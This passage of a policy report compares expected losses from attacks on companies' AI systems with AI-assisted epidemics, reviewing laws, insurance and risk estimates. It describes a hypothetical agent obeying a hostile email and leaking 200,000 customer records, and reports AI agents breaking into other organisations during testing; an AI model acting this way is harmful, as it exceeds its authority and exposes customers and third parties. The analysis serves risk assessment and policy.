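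These safeguards also need people to design tests, investigate suspicious accounts and review applications. The same investigators at Anthropic deal with data thieves and with scientists doing dangerous research, so time spent on one case leaves less for others. People outside the company don't know how often this delays work on customer data.

### Where budgets compete

The largest sums here don't compete with each other, because a bank that stops buying AI gateways won't give the money to a virus laboratory. Public spending on the two kinds of risk can compete. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST's laboratory funding would fall from $843.9 million in 2026 to a requested $729.2 million in 2027, while CAISI would gain $17 million. If CAISI's budget comes out of that total, the other laboratories would lose about $132 million. The administration says it would protect NIST's work on cybersecurity,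 privacy, AI and biotechnology, so the cuts would have to fall mainly on other work.

The same administration proposed cutting about $360 million from CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, according to MeriTalk. That is nearly 13 times CAISI's requested budget. The cut would hurt everyday security, but funding for catastrophic risk can't be its main cause, because CAISI's increase is too small to account for it.

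Competition seems strongest for staff and computing time at the testing institutes. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported a July 2026 warning from the AI Security Institute that low-cost tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that the best tests may be expensive. An institute that spends more on each cyber test has less for biology unless its budget grows. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and every new release adds to the work. Work on prompt injection, which matters directly to companies, has to compete with cyber and biology testing for the same resources.

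Legislators also have limited time, but they can pass both kinds of law in one session. In late September 2025, California's Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk from AI, and a few days later he signed one setting a stricter deadline for telling people about data breaches. The two concerns may still compete for legislators' time elsewhere.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

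SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

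Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm. A developer must report stolen model weights, for example, only if the theft leads to death or injury. The five biology projects that Anthropic described in September would therefore probably not have required a report. Under this law, the state will collect little information about failed attempts, which provide most of the evidence available before a disaster.

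New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's definitions as amended. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

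Congress might replace both state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, opens with a title on frontier AI. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, which would be a considerable loss if the federal rules were weaker.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The accompanying code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include leaks of customers' data or ordinary outages, though the Act requires developers to protect the models themselves against theft.

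### Laws on leaks and outages

Data leaks and outages at companies fall mainly under laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. NIS2, a directive on network security, covers mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital services. DORA, a regulation on digital resilience in finance, covers banks, insurers and payment companies. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents.

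| Law | What an organisation must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act's code | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
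| NIS2 | Significant incident, including an outage | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a report |
| DORA | Major computer incident, including an outage | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| SEC rule | Cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after deciding that it does |

Under the GDPR, reporting a data breach late can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with several billion euros in turnover, the maximum fine for failing to report a leaked customer list is many times California's maximum for failing to report a catastrophe. The EU rarely imposes the largest possible fines. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for breaches that pose a high risk.

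Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that more than one in five organisations with incidents involving shadow AI reported paying a fine. It also gives the average time to find and contain a breach in IBM's study as 247 days. Most of these reporting deadlines start when a company learns of the breach or decides that it is serious, so a company that complies fully may still leave customers uninformed for months. The three hosting companies where Dragos found thieves could not have reported the thefts, because they had not noticed them.

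DORA also addresses dependence on a few suppliers by letting European regulators directly supervise technology companies that the financial sector relies on. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It covered much of the computing that banks' AI services run on, but not the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. That gap will be harder to justify as banks give models more important work.

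### One leak under both sets of laws

Suppose a payments company is listed in New York and has a licensed subsidiary in Ireland. Its AI customer-service agent uses a frontier model rented from an American developer. At 9:00 on a Monday, staff discover that the agent followed instructions in a hostile email and sent an outsider the records of 200,000 customers, some in Europe and some in California.

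| When | What the payments company must do |
|---|---|
| Monday, 13:00 | Staff classify the incident as major under DORA |
| Monday, 17:00 | Send the Irish financial regulator a first notice |
| Thursday, 9:00 | Notify the Irish data protection authority |
| Thursday, 17:00 | Send the financial regulator a fuller report, if the first notice went out at the deadline |
| Tuesday of the next week | Tell investors, if managers decided on Wednesday that the leak was material |
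| Within 30 days | Notify the affected Californians |

The company must also tell its European customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk of harm, such as fraud. It doesn't have to send a separate NIS2 report, because DORA takes precedence for financial companies.

The model's developer probably has nothing to report in California. Nobody died or suffered a serious injury, and at IBM's average of $192 per customer record, the leak would cost about $38 million. The cost would pass $1 billion only at about 5.2 million records, and a court might not count lost privacy or the cost of notifying customers as property damage.

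The developer's position is less clear in Europe. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the model's failure contributed to the leak, a regulator could argue that the developer had to report it within 15 days. The developer could reply that its customer let an agent that reads outsiders' email send out records. The customer would still have to meet its own deadlines during the dispute.

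If the email had instead given a terrorist useful advice about a virus, without leaking any data, none of the payments company's deadlines would apply. The developer would probably not have to report it in California either, until someone used the advice to cause harm. For catastrophic misuse, the law therefore depends more on the developer's precautions than on incident reports.

### Security institutes and the White House accord

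The UK and US AI Safety Institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February the UK institute became the AI Security Institute. It said it would study threats including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with national security among its priorities.

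"Security" in these names mostly means national security, so the change lowered the priority of ethical harms more than it raised the priority of companies' data leaks. National security and company security overlap mainly in cybersecurity, because the same tests show whether a model could attack a power station or an ordinary company.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 has a similar emphasis. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The new order gives the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners, who get early access partly to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's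 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month may be enough to repair urgent software flaws, but it is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control: checks on models during training and use, an internal team to see that the checks work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The checks must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking other systems unintentionally. Mascellino lists no duties to protect customers' data or keep services reliable.

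The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

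Hiring an auditor by a certain date is easy to verify but shows little about safety. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many businesses rent models, are not among the six signatories.

### The first European investigations

The European Commission can enforce its rules. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models,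 among other topics.

Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents occurred. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. Constantin cites lawyers who doubt that the Act covers such tests.

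If the lawyers are right, a developer could escape the Act's duties while its most powerful models are least controlled. The investigations also matter for everyday security. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many companies get their models, and Anthropic's agents reached three other organisations. Although the Commission would be using a law about systemic risk, in practice these victims faced an ordinary break-in.

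### Insurance

A company can insure against much of the cost of a data leak, but coverage for outages is patchier and coverage for mass attacks is very limited. Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending lawsuits, whether or not a language model was involved. However, an incident in which nobody broke in may not meet a policy's definition of a security failure, such as when an employee pastes source code into a chatbot or a chatbot mistakenly offers a refund.

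Some insurers have added cover for AI. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include certain failures caused by AI. Since 2025, Armilla has sold policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Others have moved to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard contracts for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability covers injury, property damage and defamation more than data breaches, so these exclusions matter most to a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice.

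Insurance against outages often starts only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. Even a policy with an 8-hour wait would have paid nothing for the ChatGPT failures of July and November 2026 or DeepSeek's outage in March, because all three were shorter. Some policies also cover only the suppliers they name, so they are of little use if the failure begins at a company the customer has never heard of.

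Insurers are most cautious about losses that could hit many customers at once. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many commercial policies also exclude biological and chemical weapons. The US government shares insurers' losses from certified terrorist attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year, which is also the minimum damage in the Delphi panel's definition of a catastrophe. But the programme doesn't require insurers to cover biological attacks if they may lawfully exclude them from their ordinary policies.

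## Comparing frequent small losses with rare large ones

Under mid-range assumptions, the expected losses from AI-assisted epidemics and from attacks on companies' AI systems are similar, in the billions or low tens of billions of dollars a year. A tenfold change in the estimated risk of an epidemic, up or down, would make one clearly larger than the other. Forecasters disagree about that risk by more than a factor of ten, so the ranking remains uncertain.

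### A worked example

The experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models could match top virologists at troubleshooting. The difference is what models would add:

*(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 deaths = 1,200 expected deaths a year*

The 1,200 deaths a year is an average. Most years would have none, and about once every 83 years an extra epidemic would kill 100,000 people.

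Comparing deaths with breaches requires putting a dollar value on deaths. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people will give up for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current US figure, according to the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. At that value, 1,200 deaths are equivalent to $17.0 billion, or about 2,890 breaches at the $5.89 million that IBM reports as the average cost of a prompt injection breach.

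| Assumption | Figure used | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Models raise the yearly risk | From 0.3% to 1.5% | Later forecasters still said 0.3%, although models had passed the virology test |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 100,000 | This is the minimum in the survey question |
| Value of a life | $14.2 million everywhere | It is an American figure, and some US agencies have used lower ones |
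| Other damage from the epidemic | None | Illness, lost schooling and lost output also count |
| Cost of a breach | $5.89 million | It comes from at most 34 cases and leaves out harm to customers |
| Breaches that AI caused | All of them | Some attackers would have got in another way |

The total depends less on the dollar value assigned to a life than on the probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses about $8.75 million per life, which would lower the total from $17.0 billion to $10.5 billion.

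The total cost of attacks on companies' AI is harder to estimate. Verizon's latest annual report covers more than 22,000 breaches worldwide. If 21% of them involved an attack on AI, as in IBM's sample, and each cost $4.99 million, IBM's overall average, the total would be about $23 billion, more than the cost of the epidemic.

But IBM's average is probably far too high for a typical breach. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 3,321 data compromises in the United States in 2025 (*Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace*, 2026). At IBM's average, they would have cost $16.6 billion. The FBI's IC3, which collects reports of internet crime, lists losses of $435 million from data breaches and $1.3 billion from personal data breaches that year, together about a tenth as much. Many victims never report a loss, so the actual total is probably between the two figures. If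 IBM's average is ten times too high, the $23 billion falls to $2.3 billion.

| Increase in the yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Value | Equivalent breaches at $5.89m | Compared with $2.3–23bn for attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 120 | $1.7bn | 290 | Smaller |
| 0.4 points | 400 | $5.7bn | 960 | Could be either |
| 1.2 points | 1,200 | $17.0bn | 2,890 | Could be either |
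| 12 points | 12,000 | $170bn | 28,900 | Larger |

The two losses are equal when models add between 0.16 and 1.6 percentage points to the yearly risk. The 0.4-point row comes from the later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median forecast was 0.3%, or 0.7% if a new trial found fivefold uplift. Hardly any forecaster would accept a 12-point rise in the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, but a 1.2-point rise in the chance of one that kills a million gives the same 12,000 expected deaths.

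*Dual Use AI Capabilities* also estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year, using a different method. It multiplies the number of people who could make a virus, the share who would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the likely deaths. In its main scenario, AI raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, and the 90% range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The scenario assumes that models would pass two demanding tests, so it is not an estimate of today's risk.

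Both totals are incomplete. The breach total leaves out outages, runaway bills and most of what employees paste into chatbots. The epidemic total leaves out every other kind of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack on a national power grid.

### Heavy tails

Fixing the epidemic at 100,000 deaths hides the uncertainty in the death toll, which is second only to the uncertainty in the epidemic's probability. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, because a few plagues killed tens of millions.

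Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Its upper end often follows a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is

*P(size > x) = (m / x)^α*

where *m* is the smallest size that the formula covers and α, the tail index, shows how quickly large events become rare. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated an index of 0.71 from epidemics between 1600 and 1945. An epidemic ten times as severe is then only about five times as rare, so the larger epidemics contribute more to the average than the smaller ones.

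Marani and colleagues measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population. If total deaths followed the same curve, 1,000 epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths would include about 195 with at least a million, 38 with at least 10 million and seven with at least 100 million. Those seven would cause most of the deaths. A historian with records of only 50 such epidemics would have a 69% chance of finding none that large, and would then greatly underestimate the average death toll.

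When the index is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of the event, as the world's population limits an epidemic. After allowing for that limit, Cirillo and Taleb raise their estimate of the average from 4.9 million to about 7 million deaths. Corral (2020) replies in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that a different curve with a finite average, the log-normal, fits the data about as well and makes the most extreme epidemics less likely. The dispute matters less here because even Corral's curve, cut off at the world's population, implies an average of more than ten million deaths.

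A bigger problem is that these were mostly natural epidemics in a world without modern medicine. *Dual Use AI Capabilities* notes that forecasters consider human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths far less likely than the historical record suggests. Leaving out epidemics of that size lowers most of its estimates of the average from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million. More than half of the expected deaths may therefore come from a kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

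Cirillo and Taleb warn against comparing epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals hardly change. That warning applies less to data breaches, because breaches have heavy tails too. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the average loss from 719 malicious data breaches was 47 times the median, compared with a ratio of 64 for Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of cyber losses, about the same as for epidemics.

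The typical breach is small, but rare large breaches cause most of the damage. An insurer can't make its losses predictable by covering many customers, because with a tail index below 1 the average loss keeps jumping as new extreme cases arrive. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) also found that the largest possible loss of personal records grows faster than the organisation that holds them, increasing about 2.5 times when the organisation doubles in size. The data are old, but the finding is a reason to worry about a few AI providers storing the conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

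The main remaining difference is the scale of the worst imaginable harm. A breach could ruin a large company and harm most of its customers, while an epidemic could kill a large part of humanity.

### What the models add

In the worked example, the epidemic figure includes only the deaths that models would add, but the breach figure includes the full cost of each breach. A fair comparison would use *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds to what was already possible without it, for both. If half of the $23 billion in breach losses would have happened anyway, through phishing or stolen passwords, the breach total falls to $11.5 billion, less than the epidemic's $17.0 billion.

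*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) breaks the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. The paper is about misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps are just as useful for assessing a company's own losses.

| Step | A hijacked office assistant | A novice trying to make a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal hides instructions in an email to steal files | A lone attacker uses a model as a laboratory coach |
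| Existing risk | Phishing and stolen passwords already open the same files | A few dozen biological attacks since 1970, most of them fairly small |
| Existing defences | Access rights and email filters | Difficult laboratory work, police, and DNA suppliers that screen orders |
| Evidence of added risk | Attacks work in tests, but few criminal cases are public | Large gains on written tasks, but no clear gain in the laboratory with 2025 models |
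| Ease of new defences | Fairly easy if the agent can do without some of its powers | Filters and compulsory DNA screening help, but not against every route |
| Uncertainties | How often criminals try | How much 2026 models help, and who would try |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. They point out that this doesn't make the studies wrong, but it means none of the six shows an increase in risk by itself. They also judged that open models added little to the danger of criminals automatically searching software for flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. That judgement was reasonable in February 2024. By 2026 attackers had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws, though Claude is not an open model.

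A low marginal risk today can be a poor predictor of next year's risk, and comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a steady rise. Suppose each new model makes an attack 5% more likely than the previous one did. Each release seems to add little risk, but after 20 releases an attack is 2.7 times as likely. A developer should therefore compare its new model with a fixed starting point, such as an internet search without any language model, as well as with its competitors' latest products.

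Marginal risk is also only part of a decision. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no way to weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Where the next dollar goes

A larger expected loss doesn't automatically deserve more money. What matters is how much of the loss the next dollar would prevent.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost $5.89 million. It can buy protective measures for $100,000 a year each, and each one halves the remaining chance. The first saves an expected $294,500 a year, the second $147,250, and the third only $73,625, which is less than it costs. The company should stop after two, even though a breach is still possible and would cost just as much.

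The same reasoning applies to epidemics. In one scenario in the 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated that safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year, a benefit worth $12.1 billion. Even if the experts overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, it would be worth $121 million a year, about 12 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

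This makes some cheap biosecurity measures look well worth the money, but it does not show that a larger CAISI budget would achieve the same reduction. In the scenario, models already enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, far more than the Active Site trial found. The survey also includes no estimate of what the safeguards would cost.

Other forecasts also omit costs. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies, but deliberately named no budget because a number might have biased the answers. It is therefore unclear whether achieving the lower risk the panel expected would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

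IBM reports that using AI and automation in security work saves companies $1.93 million per breach on average. But companies that buy these tools may also have better staff and procedures, which could account for some of the savings.

### Who bears the cost

Companies bear much of the cost of their own leaks, but almost all the harm from an epidemic would fall on people outside the companies that contributed to it. Economists call such harm an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it.

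Legal liability would give developers only a limited incentive to prevent catastrophic misuse. At $14.2 million per life, 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion. Few companies could pay that, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so most would have little financial reason to care whether an epidemic kills 100,000 people or 10 million. This is a good argument for public spending and regulation to prevent catastrophic misuse, even if breaches cause the larger expected loss, because companies already have a reason to prevent breaches.

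Part of the same argument applies to leaks, because customers bear some of the harm. IBM counts the cost of a breach to the organisation but leaves out the cost of fraud to the people whose records were lost. American organisations sent more than 471 million notices to victims in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center.

Customers also can't easily avoid careless companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in 2025 only 30% of breached companies in the United States gave details of what had happened, whereas nearly all did so not long before. A company gains little from protecting data well if customers can't tell that it does.

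Shared outages have a similar cause. A company chooses the most popular model provider for its own convenience, without considering that its choice makes the next outage affect more of the economy. The provider may refund some fees, but this doesn't make up for the day's work its customers lose.

Governments can correct much of the harm from data leaks and outages after the event. A fine or a lawsuit makes a company pay for its customers' losses, and the prospect of paying makes other companies more careful. If someone used a model to cause an epidemic, payment afterwards would come too late and cover too little, so the rules have to take effect before any harm occurs. This is a reason to regulate both concerns, but in different ways.

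### Very small probabilities

Some people object to basing policy on small probabilities that nobody can check. For example, in the tournament that Williams describes, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median biorisk expert gave 1%, and no experiment can show which group is closer.

The objection becomes stronger as the stakes rise. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) repeats a common argument that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than six times the figure in the worked example, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities,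 so anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can make it outrank every ordinary problem.

Chen and Wang discuss the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle with the same difficulty. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained this in 1738 by arguing that extra money matters less to someone who is already rich. His explanation helps less with epidemics, because a death matters just as much when many others have died.

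The objection is convincing against one-in-a-million claims about extinction, but much less convincing against the forecasts of an epidemic. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 9% over 30 years, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 36%. Governments routinely prepare for floods that are no more likely. Being unsure of the risk isn't a reason to treat it as zero. Someone who thinks that 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% are equally plausible should use their average, about 0.4%.

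Defenders of early action also point out that some mistakes are irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can't take back a model's weights once they are widely available, but can block access to a model it hosts. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that publishing a dangerous model would cause $50 billion in expected harm. Publishing now has an expected cost of $5 billion. If a year's delay costs $1 billion and the developer can find out in that time whether the model is dangerous, it should wait, even though the model is probably safe.

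In this example, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. The developer only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold, so the lack of precise forecasts matters less. But waiting is only useful if it produces new information. If nobody runs a good laboratory trial in that year, the developer has spent $1 billion and faces the same choice again.

Cirillo and Taleb go further and argue that precaution should guide policy wherever a risk is both extreme and able to spread. They give the example of Dutch engineers, who design dykes for the highest sea levels rather than the average. But the Dutch still have to decide how high to build, and because dykes cost money, even a cautious government needs a rough idea of the probabilities.

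### Whether the protections overlap

If the same measures prevented both leaks and catastrophic misuse, there would be no need to choose between the two goals. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that AI's current effects, including those on information security, can make catastrophes from existing sources more likely. They trace possible causes and effects but don't measure how strong the links are. The Mercor leak, which helped outsiders reach the restricted Mythos model, is better evidence of a link between present and future dangers, though it is only one case.

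| Protection | Effect on enterprise harm | Effect on catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits what a thief or hijacked agent can reach | Keeps unapproved users away from restricted models |
| Monitoring | Can reveal stolen keys and unusual downloads | Can reveal weapons research or an attack in progress |
| Account checks | Make it harder to use models on a stolen account | Make it harder for banned users to return |
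| Protection of model weights | Protects the developer's property, but few customers' data | Stops thieves from running the model without safeguards |
| Biology filters | None, apart from refusing some legitimate work | Make it harder to get help with a pathogen |
| DNA-order screening | None | Makes it harder to obtain a pathogen's genetic material, with or without AI |
| Backup providers and spending limits | Reduce outages and unexpected bills | None |

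The first four do overlap, but mainly at AI developers and the companies that host their models or hold their secrets. Restricting who can read a hospital's patient records does not help prevent an epidemic. IBM found that fewer than half of breached organisations were actively securing the accounts that software and agents use. Securing those accounts would prevent many leaks, but most of these organisations have no dangerous model to protect.

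When one protection reduces both kinds of loss, separate budgets can lead to bad decisions. Suppose stricter account checks would cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent $3 million in losses from leaks and $3 million in expected harm from biological misuse. A manager responsible only for customer data would reject the checks, and so would a manager responsible only for biological misuse, even though the combined benefits exceed the cost by $1 million.

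Some protections also conflict with each other, such as zero data retention and monitoring. Open models raise the same conflict. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. But the developer also can't see what a terrorist asks a privately run model, or cut off access to it.

It is unclear how much companies would lose if developers stopped publishing the weights of their most capable models. IBM found similar rates of security incidents whether organisations used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor, and concluded that how they secured it mattered more. However, those figures cover incidents of all kinds, and a hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises may have no good substitute for an open model. The hospital might not need the most capable model, so restricting only the most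 capable ones might preserve much of the privacy benefit.
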